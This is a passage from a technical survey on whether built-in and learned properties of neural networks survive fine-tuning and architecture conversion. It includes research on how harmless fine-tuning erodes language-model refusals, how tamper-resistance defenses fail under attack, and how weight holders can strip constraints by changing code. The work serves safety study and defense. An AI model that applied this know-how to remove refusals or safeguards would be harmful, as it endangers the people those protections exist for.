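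**The choice of data.** Some harmless examples may do far more damage than others. Wang, Zhang and colleagues found that harmless fine-tuning steadily moved the weights in the same direction as harmful data would have. Qwen3-8B lost little of its safety early in this movement, but lost most of it as the movement continued. The researchers scored each example for risk and used LoRA to fine-tune separate models on groups of 1,000 examples, all from the Dolly dataset. The table gives harmful answer rates.

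| Model | Riskiest group | Second | Third | Fourth | Safest group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 71.3% | 29.5% | 10.2% | 7.3% | 2.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 79.8% | 57.3% | 37.5% | 5.3% | 4.7% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 45.3% | 14.7% | 5.5% | 2.6% | 0.4% |

Guo and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion. When they fine-tuned on the 100 examples whose gradients conflicted least with safety, the harmful answer rate still rose to between 53% and 71%. They concluded that conflicting examples make the damage worse but that ordinary drift is enough to cause it. However, they chose the 100 examples with two older scoring methods, so the examples may not have been very safe. In Wang, Zhang and colleagues' comparison, those methods ranked the groups correctly in only one of twelve tests.

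The training settings also matter. When Wang, Zhang and colleagues trained all the weights of Qwen3-8B at a tenth of the learning rate Guo and colleagues used, even the riskiest group led to harmful answers only 10.7% of the time. The comparison is rough because the models and test questions differed.

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Offset Learning*, argue that fine-tuning examples are risky when they teach the model a general shift from refusing to answering. Ordinary harmless data did comparatively little damage in their experiments. They compared two sets of harmless requests that Llama-3.1-8B initially refused about equally often, 94% and 91% of the time, and trained the model to answer them. The model later complied with 5% of harmful requests when it could fit the new answers by learning a narrow rule, and with 69% when it could not. Each result comes from a single training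 run, but the gap is large. It suggests that the subject of the data matters less than the change in behavior that the data require, so a developer who fine-tunes a model to be less overcautious should take particular care to test whether it still refuses harmful requests.

### Protecting refusals during fine-tuning

Several methods preserve or restore much of the safety training. The simplest is to include safety examples. After fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, Guo and colleagues needed 10 safety examples to bring the harmful answer rate back to zero, and 50 were enough after 5,000 harmless ones. General ability mostly stayed the same, although one model lost 11 points on a reading test. *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models* (2025) proves, under its assumptions, that mixing in safety data reduces the loss of safety. It also analyses a second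 strategy, keeping the weights close to those of the original model.

Other methods restrict the direction of the changes. According to *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026), SafeLoRA subtracts the unaligned base model's weights from the safety-trained model's. The difference defines a set of safe directions, and SafeLoRA projects an adapter onto them when it is too far from them. *RefusalGuard* (2026) instead preserves the internal geometry involved in refusing. In its experiments, ordinary LoRA fine-tuning on school mathematics problems substantially weakened refusals in two models, though less than harmful data did. RefusalGuard prevented much of that loss while keeping competitive mathematics scores.

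The type of training can also matter. *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (2025) fine-tuned models by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program rewards the model's own answers when they are correct. The models' reasoning improved and their safety did not get worse. This is probably the clearest case of learned safety surviving useful fine-tuning without special protection, and it shows that results from training on example answers don't necessarily apply to other kinds of training.

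Like the Parseval penalty, these protections are part of the training procedure, so they help only if the person fine-tuning the model chooses to use them. Kim and colleagues' method comes closest to a parameterization. It records the inputs that each layer receives on harmful requests paired with refusals, and finds the directions in which those inputs vary most. It then expresses the layer's weights in terms of these directions, freezes the 10% of coefficients that most affect the refusals, and trains the rest.

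While the procedure is in use, the frozen coefficients are guaranteed to keep their values however the others change, but the model isn't guaranteed to keep refusing harmful requests. In the example above, the weights are (1.25, 0.75) and their sum is frozen. If fine-tuning also changes an earlier layer so that a harmful request now gives the input (1, 0.6), the response drops from 2 to 1.7. The harmful answer rate of 14.7% is much lower than 53.8%, but it is a measurement on particular data, as it would be for any other learned property.

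### Models meant to resist modification

Someone who releases a model's weights can't control how others will train it, so developers have tried changing the safety training before release to make refusals harder to remove. *TAMPERBENCH* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested how well this works on 21 models with up to 8 billion parameters, including five with published defenses. Each model underwent nine kinds of modification, two of which were ordinary harmless fine-tuning. For each combination of model and modification, the researchers tried 40 training settings and kept the most harmful result in which the model lost no more than a tenth of its score on a general test.

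Harmfulness was scored from 0 to 1, and each of the 21 models scored above 0.74 under at least one modification. A defense called TAR lowered the highest harmfulness score for Llama-3-8B-Instruct by 0.12, but even before modification, the defended model scored only 0.18 on the general test, compared with about 0.45 for the undefended one. Another defense, CRL, reduced average harmfulness after harmless fine-tuning from 0.35 to 0.26 but made almost no difference against deliberate attacks.

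Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defenses to three models themselves, and none withstood the full set of attacks while preserving the model's ability. Some helped against a much weaker attack. After tuning, a defense called Booster reduced the harmfulness score of Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07 under that attack, but it failed against the full-strength version. In preliminary tests, models with 32 and 70 billion parameters had harmfulness scores of 0.86 to 0.93, so larger models don't seem to be safer in this respect.

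The search over settings helps explain why earlier results looked better. According to a review that Hossain and colleagues cite, developers of defenses often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training steps, while independent testers find that the best defenses last several hundred steps. The benchmark covers only defenses that teach a model to refuse, and leaves out models that never learned the dangerous knowledge.

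### Safety training during pretraining

If refusals are fragile because models learn them late and from little data, teaching safety earlier might make it last. *Can Native Safety Travel?* (2026) cites recent studies in which models that learned safety in pretraining kept it substantially better under later fine-tuning than models that learned it only in post-training. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) changed how the pretraining text discussed AI. Models trained on more favorable accounts of AI behavior remained better aligned after all the models received the same post-training on 2.15 million conversations and 270,000 pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

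Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Safe Data*, inserted a short label, "safe" or "unsafe", after roughly every hundred words of pretraining text. The model learns to label its own answers this way and to stop when the label is "unsafe". Their 1.7-billion-parameter model gave fewer harmful answers than an ordinary one, whether the fine-tuning was harmless or harmful. The method also changes post-training, so the improvement can't be attributed to pretraining alone.

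The benefit of early training may depend on which aspect of safety is measured. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) trained models on a desired character from the start, then continued training them on chemistry texts. The values of all the models weakened, but those trained on the character from the start stayed ahead of the others. Resistance to prompts designed to defeat refusals fell under every method, including early training. Replaying safety data as 5% of the new training mix restored both the values and the resistance.

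These results somewhat support the idea that models drift back toward their pretraining. Early training changes the weights from which fine-tuning starts, and apparently how much fine-tuning it takes to undo the safe behavior, but it doesn't guarantee safety.

### Knowledge that the model never learned

A model can also be safer because it lacks dangerous knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens of text. For some models, they first removed documents related to biological threats. The stricter filter removed 8% or 9% of the documents. They then tested the models on biology questions that serve as a harmless proxy for dangerous knowledge. The models trained on filtered text did far worse on these questions than one trained on unfiltered text, with no apparent loss of ability in other subjects.

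Further training on ordinary encyclopedia text did not change the filtered models' scores on these questions. That training quickly disabled a post-training safeguard that suppresses the same knowledge in an unfiltered model. The filtered models also resisted 10,000 steps of training on about 300 million tokens of text about the missing subject, while earlier safeguards had lasted a few hundred steps at most.

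This missing knowledge is neither an architectural guarantee nor a trained refusal. The unfiltered model has the same architecture and does have the knowledge, so the property fails at that model's setting of θ and can't be architectural. A trained refusal leaves the underlying abilities in the weights, where a small change can expose them. But the filtered model's weights lack the facts, so fine-tuning has to supply them, and gradient descent can't recover them from encyclopedia articles that don't mention them.

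The protection therefore depends on how hard it is to get the right data. The 300 million tokens are less than 0.1% of the amount used in pretraining, and training on them took about 17 hours on two processors. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that this is not much computation, and that anyone able to run 100 steps could probably run thousands. They expect the text to cost more than the computation. The biology text they used is fairly harmless and comes from a collection of datasets and tests that cost more than $200,000 to make. Truly dangerous text would require scarce expertise.

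Filtering has other limits. A filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone supplies in the prompt, and none of the defenses O'Brien and colleagues tried withstood a combination of attacks. A model may also work out what the filter removed. Li and colleagues showed this with invented drugs and effects, where the only forbidden requests ask which drug causes a harmful effect. They removed every sentence that directly answered such a request but kept those stating what each drug does. The model learned to work backward from effect to drug, and after harmless fine-tuning it gave forbidden answers 43% of the time. Removing every mention of harmful effects cut this almost to zero, but accuracy on permitted questions fell from 73% to 54%. With safety verdicts in the training text, the model gave forbidden answers 2% of the time, and its accuracy on permitted questions was 75%.

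Filtering also works better for some kinds of safety than for others. O'Brien and colleagues tested another group's models, whose pretraining data had been filtered for toxic and harmful content, and found that these models didn't consistently resist fine-tuning better than models trained on unfiltered data. They suggest that filtering can remove precise facts because few documents contain them, but that a tendency such as rudeness or willingness to help with anything doesn't depend on particular facts and can arise from almost any text.

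### No model with built-in refusals

All of these experiments compare one learned form of safety with another. None includes a model whose architecture guarantees that it will refuse harmful requests, because nobody knows how to build one. Designers can build in equivariance or a spectral norm limit because these are exact conditions on matrices. But whether a request is harmful depends on its meaning, and often on who is asking and why, and nobody can write that as a condition on weights.

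Even measuring refusals requires a trained model. Qi and colleagues used GPT-4 as the judge, and Guo and colleagues used a smaller related model. Li and colleagues invented their world of drugs partly because safety is not as clearly defined in the real world. Their rule forbids asking which drug causes heart failure, but a real pharmacist might have good reason to ask.

Some simple properties of text can be built into a language model. If the code sets a word's score to minus infinity before each word is selected, the model can't produce that word at any setting of its weights. It can still convey the same information in other words, so blocking the word doesn't stop the model from giving harmful information.

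MACE's rotation symmetry survived every kind of fine-tuning in the experiments on atoms, while Llama's refusals often did not survive fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples. But the two cases differ in the kind of property as well as in how it is enforced, so it is difficult to conclude from them that building a property into the architecture makes it more durable.

| | Built into the architecture | Learned |
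|---|---|---|
| Simple, exactly definable property, such as rotation symmetry | Survives any change to the trainable parameters | Few tests under fine-tuning |
| Property that depends on meaning, such as refusing harmful requests | No known example | Often weakens, sometimes survives |

Some learned properties survive fine-tuning much better than others. Guo and colleagues trained Llama and Qwen to answer science questions, then fine-tuned them on the same kind of harmless data that had damaged the refusals. Accuracy fell from 90.9% to 77.4% in Llama and from 96.1% to 91.4% in Qwen. In versions with extra refusal training, the share of harmful answers rose from zero to about 60% and 68%. The models had learned both the science and the refusals through fine-tuning, so the difference between learned and built-in properties can't explain why the science survived so much better. The lack of biology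 knowledge also lasted well, although nothing in the architecture protected it.

The motives for trying to break these properties also differ. People search for ways to remove a model's refusals, and Hossain and colleagues deliberately looked for the worst case. Hardly anyone wants to break the rotation symmetry of an interatomic potential, so no one has made a comparable search for ways to break it in models that learned it.

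A fair comparison would keep the property the same and change only how the model acquires it. The invented world of drugs would allow this for refusals, since its forbidden requests are exactly defined. A researcher could write the rule into one model's code, train another model to follow it, and fine-tune both on the same harmless data. The coded rule would hold throughout, so the experiment would show how much of its refusal behavior the trained model loses without such a rule, and how much the coded rule lowers accuracy on permitted questions.

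## Experiments that change a trained model's architecture

A rule in a model's code holds through any amount of fine-tuning, but only while people keep running that code. Anyone with the weights can load them into a different program. Researchers often do this, for example to make a model faster or easier to study, and their results give some idea of how difficult the change is.

### The embedding argument

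Let f(x; θ) be a network with a built-in constraint and g(x; φ) a larger network without one. Suppose that for every θ there is a φ such that

f(x; θ) = g(x; φ) for every input x

In *Net2Net*, Chen, Goodfellow and Shlens (2015) call the step from f to g function-preserving and use it to enlarge a trained network without training from scratch. Right after the step, g has every input-output property that f had. But nothing in g's graph preserves those properties when its weights φ change, so any property that f's architecture guaranteed is now a learned one.

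We can always build a suitable g by adding λ·n(x; ψ) to f(x; θ), where n is any network with the same inputs and outputs as f, and λ starts at 0. For Model A with n(x) = x, this gives w|x| + λx, which is Model B in different coordinates, so a single fine-tuning step can now break the symmetry.

The guarantee therefore depended on both the graph and the weights. Exporting a Cayley layer's matrix as plain numbers is another example, because it removes the transform that keeps the matrix orthogonal when the weights change.

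A recipient can even break a symmetry by changing the network's input, without changing the network itself. Suppose a network outputs the length of a vector, which rotation doesn't affect. If the code first adds the fixed vector (1, 0) to every input, the input (1, 0) gives 2, but the same input rotated a quarter turn, (0, 1), gives 1.41. *Positional Encoding is All You Need for Scalable Equivariance Constraint Relaxation* proves a stronger result for a fixed extra input that no transformation leaves unchanged. If an equivariant architecture can approximate every equivariant function of the data and the extra input together, fixing the extra input lets it approximate any continuous function of the data.

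Copying can also weaken a Lipschitz certificate before any training. One Net2Net operation widens a layer by duplicating a neuron and halving the outgoing weights of both copies, which leaves the network's outputs unchanged. But if the layer's matrix was orthogonal, repeating one of its rows raises its spectral norm to √2, while the next layer's norm stays at 1. The product of the layer norms rises to √2, so a margin of 1.0 certifies a radius of 0.50 instead of 0.71. Someone who knows about the certificate can avoid this by multiplying the weights into and out of both copies by 1/√2 instead.

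### Distillation

Distillation can train a new network, the student, to reproduce the outputs of an old one, the teacher, without copying its weights. The loss is often the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which sums p·log(p/q) over the possible answers, where p is the teacher's probability for an answer and q is the student's. It is zero only when the two sets of probabilities match. If the teacher gives two answers probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 and the student gives them 0.6 and 0.4, the loss is 0.09.

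The student can have any architecture, and this loss needs only the teacher's outputs. The student learns the teacher's properties only to the extent that they show in the teacher's outputs on the training inputs. If Model B learns only from Model A's outputs at positive inputs, it can match them perfectly without changing b, the weight for negative inputs.

Distillation without copying weights probably takes much more compute than conversion. Chen, Goodfellow and Shlens tried a related method, in which a new network with random weights learned to predict the old network's internal values. It was not meaningfully faster than ordinary training, so they switched to copying weights. Most of the figures below come from conversions that reuse the old weights, and they don't measure how much compute distillation from scratch would take.

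### Convolutions without their constraints

On a ring of four numbers, a convolution whose filter has weights a and b is the same as multiplying by a matrix with these rows:

(a, b, 0, 0), (0, a, b, 0), (0, 0, a, b), (b, 0, 0, a)

The convolution has two trainable numbers and the plain matrix has sixteen. After the convolution is copied into the matrix, training can make the matrix's repeated entries differ and its zeros nonzero.

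d'Ascoli, Sagun and colleagues (2019), in *Finding the Needle in the Haystack with Convolutions*, did this with a small image classifier. They trained a three-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10 for 150 passes and saved copies along the way. They then rewrote each copy as a fully connected network, in which every output of a layer can depend on every input, and trained it freely for another 100 passes.

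The convolutional network reached about 72% accuracy, compared with about 55% for a fully connected network trained from scratch. The converted copies kept improving or stayed level, and some that were converted after about 20 training passes ended up more accurate than the convolutional network. Even a copy converted before any training reached about 62.5%.

The copies also stayed close to convolutions. The weights that a convolution would have fixed at zero never made up more than 8% of the total norm, compared with about 97% in an ordinary fully connected network. This share was smaller when the conversion happened later. So a property can still hold approximately for a long time after the architecture stops enforcing it. However, the data were the same before and after conversion, and a fully trained network has little left to learn from them. New data could move the weights much farther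 from a convolution.

The plain version of even a simple convolutional network can take several orders of magnitude more memory, so a copy that computes the same function may exist but be impractical. Choosing a better target architecture can avoid this. In *Transformed CNNs*, d'Ascoli, Sagun and colleagues (2021) converted 3×3 convolutions into attention layers with nine parallel parts, called heads. Each head takes its input from one of the nine positions the filter covers and applies the filter's weights for that position.

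For a ResNet-50, this raised the number of parameters only from 36 to 38 million, because the extra matrices for attention are much smaller than the filters. They converted only the last stage of the network, since attention takes too much computation in the early layers, where the resolution is high. Fine-tuning took 6 hours on 16 processors, while the original training had taken 33. It raised accuracy on ImageNet from 78.8% to 81.0%, though the same fine-tuning without attention also raised it to 80.4%. They deliberately made the new layers only approximate the convolutions at first, because a network that starts as an exact copy may never learn to use the extra flexibility of attention.

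A converted layer can respond to distant parts of the image, which a single 3×3 convolution can't do with any weights. It also generally loses the convolution's global Lipschitz bound, because it contains standard attention.

### Removing LayerNorm

Nearly all large transformers contain normalization layers. LayerNorm, a common type, subtracts the mean from a token's internal values and divides by their standard deviation. It then applies a trained scale and shift. Before the scale and shift, (1, 3) and (10, 30) both become (−1, 1). This design guarantees that multiplying a token's values by a positive number doesn't change the layer's output, apart from the slight effect of a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.

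This makes the model harder to analyse, because LayerNorm divides the output of every part by a standard deviation that all the parts affect. In *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning*, Heimersheim (2024) therefore replaced the standard deviation with a fixed average. If that average is 1, (10, 30) becomes (−10, 10), so the guarantee no longer holds. Unlike with the copied convolutions, the new network doesn't compute the same function as the old one, so it needs further training to recover.

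Removing LayerNorm from every layer at once damaged GPT-2 small, a language model with about 120 million parameters, beyond repair. Removing it one layer at a time worked, and took about 500 million tokens of text and two hours on one processor. The resulting model had a cross-entropy loss of 3.000 on the OpenWebText dataset, compared with 2.966 for a control model that had the same fine-tuning but kept LayerNorm. This loss is lower when a model gives the correct next token a higher probability. On a test of everyday reasoning, the two models scored 29.5% and 30.0%.

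Heimersheim estimates that a loss difference of 0.05 corresponds to shrinking the model from 117 to 93 million parameters. That difference is substantial for a commercial model but small for someone whose aim is to remove the layer.

*Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters, and added a penalty to keep the standard deviations of tokens similar. *Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers* (Kanavalau, Amo Alonso and Lall, 2026) gradually changed all the layers together. Each layer computes g times the normalized values plus (1 − g) times a fixed rescaling, and g falls smoothly from 1 to 0 during training.

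The table gives the loss on OpenWebText.

| GPT-2 size | Original | Fine-tuned with LayerNorm | LayerNorm removed one layer at a time | LayerNorm removed gradually |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 3.101 | 3.013 | 3.080 | 3.069 |
| Medium | 2.815 | 2.739 | 2.764 | 2.772 |
| Large | 2.662 | 2.624 | 2.638 | 2.623 |
| XL | 2.557 | 2.480 | 2.505 | 2.531 |

Every altered model has a lower loss than the original because it was fine-tuned on OpenWebText. Compared with the fine-tuned control, removal raised the loss by between 0 and 0.07. Baroni and colleagues found that longer training didn't close the gap. Some of their runs failed when the gradients grew out of control, and the two larger models required a lot of expensive trial and error with the training settings.

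The XL model without LayerNorm also had a serious failure that average loss hid. On The Pile, a more varied collection of text, its mean loss was 130, compared with 2.44 for the original. Its median loss was 1.09, close to the original's 1.01, so a very small number of passages caused almost all of the increase in the mean. These passages contained tokens that never occur in OpenWebText, such as control characters. On the remaining text, the model's mean loss was 2.40, only 0.03 above the original's.

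Kanavalau and colleagues' analysis suggests how this can happen. Suppose a model gives the correct token a score of 2 and the only alternative a score of 1. The correct token then has a probability of 73%. Doubling the model's last internal values doubles both scores and raises that probability to 88%. With LayerNorm just before the output, this doubling has no effect. Without it, training can reduce the loss on tokens the model already gets right by making the scores larger and larger. The model becomes overconfident, and an unusual input may then produce an extreme wrong answer.

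They counter this with a penalty that keeps the internal values near a fixed size. Like the Parseval penalty, it works only approximately and only while it is part of training. It helped in practice. Their XL model had a loss of 2.65 on The Pile with all normalization removed, and 2.53 with only the final LayerNorm kept.

### Removing the causal mask

Most language models produce text one token at a time and have a causal mask in their attention layers. For each token, the mask sets the attention scores of all later tokens to minus infinity, which makes their attention weights zero. The output at any position therefore cannot depend on later tokens, whatever values the model's weights take.

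The mask helps when generating text, but it is a drawback when people want a vector that summarizes a whole passage, for example to use in a search engine. In *LLM2Vec*, BehnamGhader, Adlakha and colleagues (2024) removed the mask from four models with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters. Removing it takes a trivial code change and leaves all the weights unchanged.

The models then needed training to use the extra information. In the first stage, they filled in hidden tokens using the text on both sides. For the larger models, this took 100 minutes on one processor. A second stage, lasting three hours, trained them to produce similar vectors for two slightly altered passes over the same sentence and different vectors for different sentences. Both stages trained only low-rank adapters.

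The scores below are averages over 56 datasets that test how well the vectors capture meaning.

| Model | With the mask | Mask removed, no training | After the first stage | After both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 44.0 | 30.6 | 48.8 | 56.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 42.5 | 46.9 | 49.4 | 56.8 |

Removing the causal attention mask badly hurt Llama's performance at first, but less than two hours of training raised it above its original level. Mistral improved immediately, which surprised BehnamGhader and colleagues. The gain from the second training stage is weak evidence about the effect of removing the mask, because that stage trains a different skill.

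They also checked directly whether later text now affected the vectors for earlier text. They compared the vectors for the shared beginning of sentences that had different endings. With the mask, these vectors must be identical. After conversion, the 1.3-billion-parameter model gave more similar vectors when the endings had similar meanings, so the endings were affecting the vectors for the beginning.

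Part of the difficulty comes from how models represent position. Lv, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse*, explain that Llama's attention depends on the relative position of two tokens. In ordinary training, a token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so the model is never trained to attend to, for example, a token three places later (a relative position of +3). The researchers avoid this problem by treating that token as if it were three places earlier.

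A more thorough conversion takes far more text. In *BidirLM*, Boizard, Deschamps-Berger and colleagues (2026) converted Gemma 3 and Qwen3 models with 270 million to 1.7 billion parameters. Their first experiments used 10 billion tokens, and some later ones used 30 billion. The longer training on English text made the models forget other things, and the smallest Gemma, for example, lost 7 points on a test of searching Arabic text.

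Averaging the converted weights with those of the original causal model helped recover what the models had forgotten, and worked best with roughly equal shares. The merged models could still use context from both sides. Although about half of each merged weight came from a model that had always run with the causal mask, averaging couldn't restore the mask because it was part of the computation graph, not the weights.

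### Replacing attention in larger models

Standard attention compares each new token with all the earlier ones, so the memory it needs grows with the length of the text. Linear attention instead keeps a summary of fixed size, a matrix S that it updates at each token:

S_t = F_t S_{t−1} + k_tᵀv_t

Here k_t and v_t are row vectors that the layer computes from the current token, and F_t controls how much of the old summary to keep. The size of S is the same for all weights and any length of text. Conversion to linear attention therefore adds a built-in limit on memory and removes direct access to earlier tokens.

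Goldstein, Alcaide and colleagues (2025), in *RADLADS*, converted Qwen2.5 models with 7, 32 and 72 billion parameters using 350 to 700 million tokens, less than 0.005% of the text used to train the originals. The largest conversion cost less than $2,000, and they report quality close to the original's.

Many conversions replace only some of the attention layers. In *Hybrid Linear Attention Done Right*, Chen, Thai and colleagues (2026) describe HALO, a method that keeps a quarter of the attention layers. It copies the old attention matrices into the new layers and trains each new layer to reproduce the output of the one it replaces. It then repairs the whole network by distilling from the original model and, finally, training on longer texts. The process takes 2.3 billion tokens, while five earlier methods needed between 7 and 400 billion.

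The starting values account for some of this variation. The original model's attention matrices contain no values for the parts that control how the summary fades or takes in new information. In *Taylor-Calibrate* (2026), choosing those values from measurements of the original model's attention cut the training needed to reach the same quality by a factor of 4.9 to 9.2.

Good results on standard tests can be misleading here too. Chen, Thai and colleagues report that earlier hybrids matched the original models on short texts but did much worse on long ones, and handling long texts is the main reason to use linear attention. They also warn that conversion may weaken a model's ability to follow instructions and the effects of its alignment training. Changing the architecture can therefore damage learned properties as well as built-in ones.

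Conversion also works at a larger scale. *LLaDA2.0* (2025) converted language models with up to 100 billion parameters into diffusion models, which start from masked text and fill it in over several steps instead of writing strictly from left to right. The converted models were competitive with the originals.

### Resistance to conversion

None of these models was built to resist conversion. Developers include LayerNorm to make training stable and the causal mask to let a model learn from every token while generating text in order. The conversions needed little further training, which shows that these parts are easy to remove or replace, but a developer who wanted to protect a property might make the rest of the network depend on it more heavily.

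The embedding argument limits what such a design could achieve. An extra path that starts at λ = 0 leaves every output unchanged, so adding it can't damage the model. Any resistance would have to come from the training that follows, for example if the network lost its abilities whenever it moved away from the constraint. GPT-2 broke when all its LayerNorms were removed at once, but removing them gradually avoided this, so an effective defense would also need to withstand gradual changes.

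The evidence is also uneven across sizes and properties. The LayerNorm experiments used models with up to 1.5 billion parameters, and the mask experiments used models with up to 8 billion. The conversions of models with 72 and 100 billion parameters changed attention and the order of generation. None of the studies removed a certified Lipschitz bound or an exact rotation symmetry from a trained model and measured how far the property decayed, and none tested refusals before and after conversion. They mostly judged success by task performance, which shows whether the converted model is still useful but not which other properties it kept.

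### Adding a constraint after training

The graph can also change in the other direction. To make any trained network f equivariant, we can run it on every transformed copy of the input, undo the transformation on each output, and average:

f̄(x) = average over g of g⁻¹f(gx)

If we transform x first, the average contains the same terms in a different order, each with that transformation applied, so f̄ is equivariant. This is true for any weights f might have. The architecture of the whole procedure therefore guarantees the symmetry, which survives later fine-tuning of f as long as people keep the averaging step.

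After plain fine-tuning, Model B had a = 1.4 and b = 1, so it output 2.8 at x = 2 and 2 at x = −2. Averaging the outputs at x and −x gives 2.4 at both points. If the task has the symmetry, averaging also removes the part of the squared error that comes from inconsistent answers, as shown by the decomposition Shen and colleagues used for molecules.

The drawback is that each prediction requires running the network once per transformation. This is practical for four quarter turns but impossible for all rotations in space, so people often average over a limited set and get only approximate symmetry. *Positional Encoding is All You Need for Scalable Equivariance Constraint Relaxation* also mentions canonicalization, which turns each input to a standard orientation and then runs the network once. For Model B, this amounts to replacing x with |x|, which gives 2.8 at both inputs without using b.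 In more complicated cases, the standard orientation can jump when the input changes slightly. For instance, if the rule is to lay a rectangle's longer side flat, a small change to a nearly square rectangle can switch which side is longer and turn the result by 90 degrees.

A user can add energy conservation in a similar way. If an interatomic potential predicts energy and forces separately, the user can discard the force output and compute the forces from the slope of the energy, as MACE does, which guarantees that they conserve energy. The new forces may be inaccurate at first, because a model can predict energies well at its training points and still get the slopes between them wrong. Further training on forces can correct this. A model that outputs only forces first needs a new energy output.

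Some developers loosen a constraint during training and restore it at the end. In *Improving Equivariant Model Training via Constraint Relaxation*, Pertigkiozoglou and Chatzipantazis (2024) added symmetry-breaking terms to an equivariant network's layers, then gradually shrank them to zero. The finished networks were exactly equivariant and often made better predictions on new data than networks that had kept the constraint throughout.

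Adding a vector λp to the input, where p is fixed and λ is a number that falls to zero, does the same with much less computation. If the network has Lipschitz bound L and the transformations preserve lengths, the equivariance error is at most 2λL‖p‖, because transforming the data but not p has the same effect as moving the added vector by at most 2λ‖p‖. In the example with lengths, reducing λ from 1 to 0.1 cuts the difference between the two outputs from 0.59 to about 0.1. In tests on five architectures, this approach matched or improved on training with the strict constraint.

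Lv and colleagues similarly removed the causal mask from Llama models, letting them attend in both directions while learning invented facts about people, then restored it for use. After ordinary fine-tuning, the models could describe a person when given the name, but they scored 0% when asked for the name that matched a description. Models trained without the mask scored about 70%. Restoring the mask made the outputs independent of later tokens again, regardless of how training had changed the weights.

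## Released and hosted systems: who can change the computational graph

The people who made the conversions above had a model's weights and could run them in a modified program. Many people who fine-tune a model have less access than that. An architectural guarantee binds some of them and not others:

| Who | What they can change | Accidental loss of a guarantee | Deliberate removal |
|---|---|---|---|
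| Customer of a hosted fine-tuning service | Training data and a few settings | Ruled out | Ruled out |
| User who runs published weights in the publisher's code | Every weight | Ruled out | Easy |
| Weight holder (anyone with a copy of the weights) who runs them in other code | Every weight and the graph | Possible if the new code omits the constraint | Easy |

The table covers cases where the guarantee applies to everything the person can train, including any adapters. Anyone who has downloaded the weights can stop using the publisher's code at any time, so the people in the last two rows can do the same things and differ only in what they choose to do.

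### Fine-tuning as a hosted service

In a hosted service, the customer uploads examples, and the provider trains and runs the model. According to Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning*, the customer chooses a base model, supplies a data file, and sets the number of passes through the data, the adapter size and a multiplier for the learning rate. The adapter size must come from a fixed list that runs from 1 to 32. No setting changes which operations the model performs. Google then combines the new parameters with the original model and runs the result on its own servers.

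Amazon and Microsoft offer similar choices. AWS's *Custom model hyperparameters* lists only three adjustable numbers for Amazon's Nova Micro, Lite and Pro models: the number of passes through the data (up to five), the learning rate (between 0.000001 and 0.0001), and the number of steps over which the learning rate rises to the chosen value. Microsoft uses LoRA for its customers' fine-tuning, and customers of its serverless service can't download the fine-tuned model.

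At this level, an architectural guarantee therefore holds against both accidental and deliberate interference, provided that the adapters preserve it. A causal mask remains intact with any adapter. A Lipschitz bound would need adapters that are applied inside the parameterization or have a limited norm, but the provider can make that choice once for all its customers.

The provider also writes the training script, so the customer can't leave out any protections it includes, such as the Parseval penalty or a share of safety examples in every training run, though their effect is only approximate.

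### A guarantee that hosted models already have

Programs often need a model's answer in a fixed format, such as a record with one numeric field called "value". The developer describes the format in a schema, which lists the fields and what each may contain. OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) reports that a version of GPT-4o trained on complicated schemas matched the required format 93% of the time on OpenAI's test, while an older GPT-4 did so less than 40% of the time. OpenAI then added a rule to the code that selects each token, setting the probability of every token the schema doesn't allow next to zero. With this rule, the model matched the format every time.

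Both versions involve the same model and the same property, so comparing them is a fairer test of learned against built-in behavior than comparing MACE's symmetry with Llama's refusals. OpenAI doesn't report how far the 93% would fall after fine-tuning. The rule doesn't depend on the weights, so it also works for fine-tuned models, and OpenAI supports using it with them.

The model can still refuse a request or reach its length limit before it finishes the record, and the number in the "value" field can be wrong.

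The rule can also make answers worse. Google Cloud's documentation from December 2025 lists this as a known issue for tuned Gemini models, which happens because their training doesn't apply the rule. Suppose a tuned model gives a probability of 90% to a token that the schema forbids, and 6% and 4% to two tokens that it allows. The rule removes the forbidden token and rescales the other two to 60% and 40%. The answer then has the right format but contains a token to which the model originally gave a probability of at most 6%. Google advises customers not to apply the rule to tuned models and to rely on the format the model has learned, which improves the answers but no longer guarantees their format.

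### What a provider can do about learned behavior

No comparable rule protects refusals. Stanford HAI (2024), Stanford University's institute for human-centered AI, warned that customers could accidentally weaken a model's safety training just by using OpenAI's fine-tuning service. The adapters and capped learning rates of hosted services don't prevent this damage, but they probably reduce it, since LoRA harmed refusals much less than full fine-tuning did when the datasets were small.

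A provider can instead test each fine-tuned model before anyone uses it, since fine-tuning can change learned properties. In documentation from March 2025, Microsoft describes an automatic test that blocks deployment if a fine-tuned model produces harmful content too often. The customer learns which categories of harm the test detected and can revise the training data and try again.

Microsoft also applies content filters by default to models it serves through its interface. Customers can't access the code that runs the filters, so they can switch them off only if Microsoft offers that option. Fine-tuning the model doesn't affect whether the filters run, but how much harmful content they catch depends on their own training and on whether the fine-tuned model's answers resemble what the filters learned to detect.

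None of this binds the provider, who can change the graph or withdraw the model. OpenAI closed its self-serve fine-tuning to new customers in May 2026, and its remaining customers can't start new training jobs after January 6, 2027. Models they have already fine-tuned will run only as long as the base models do. OpenAI will shut down versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on January 14, 2027.

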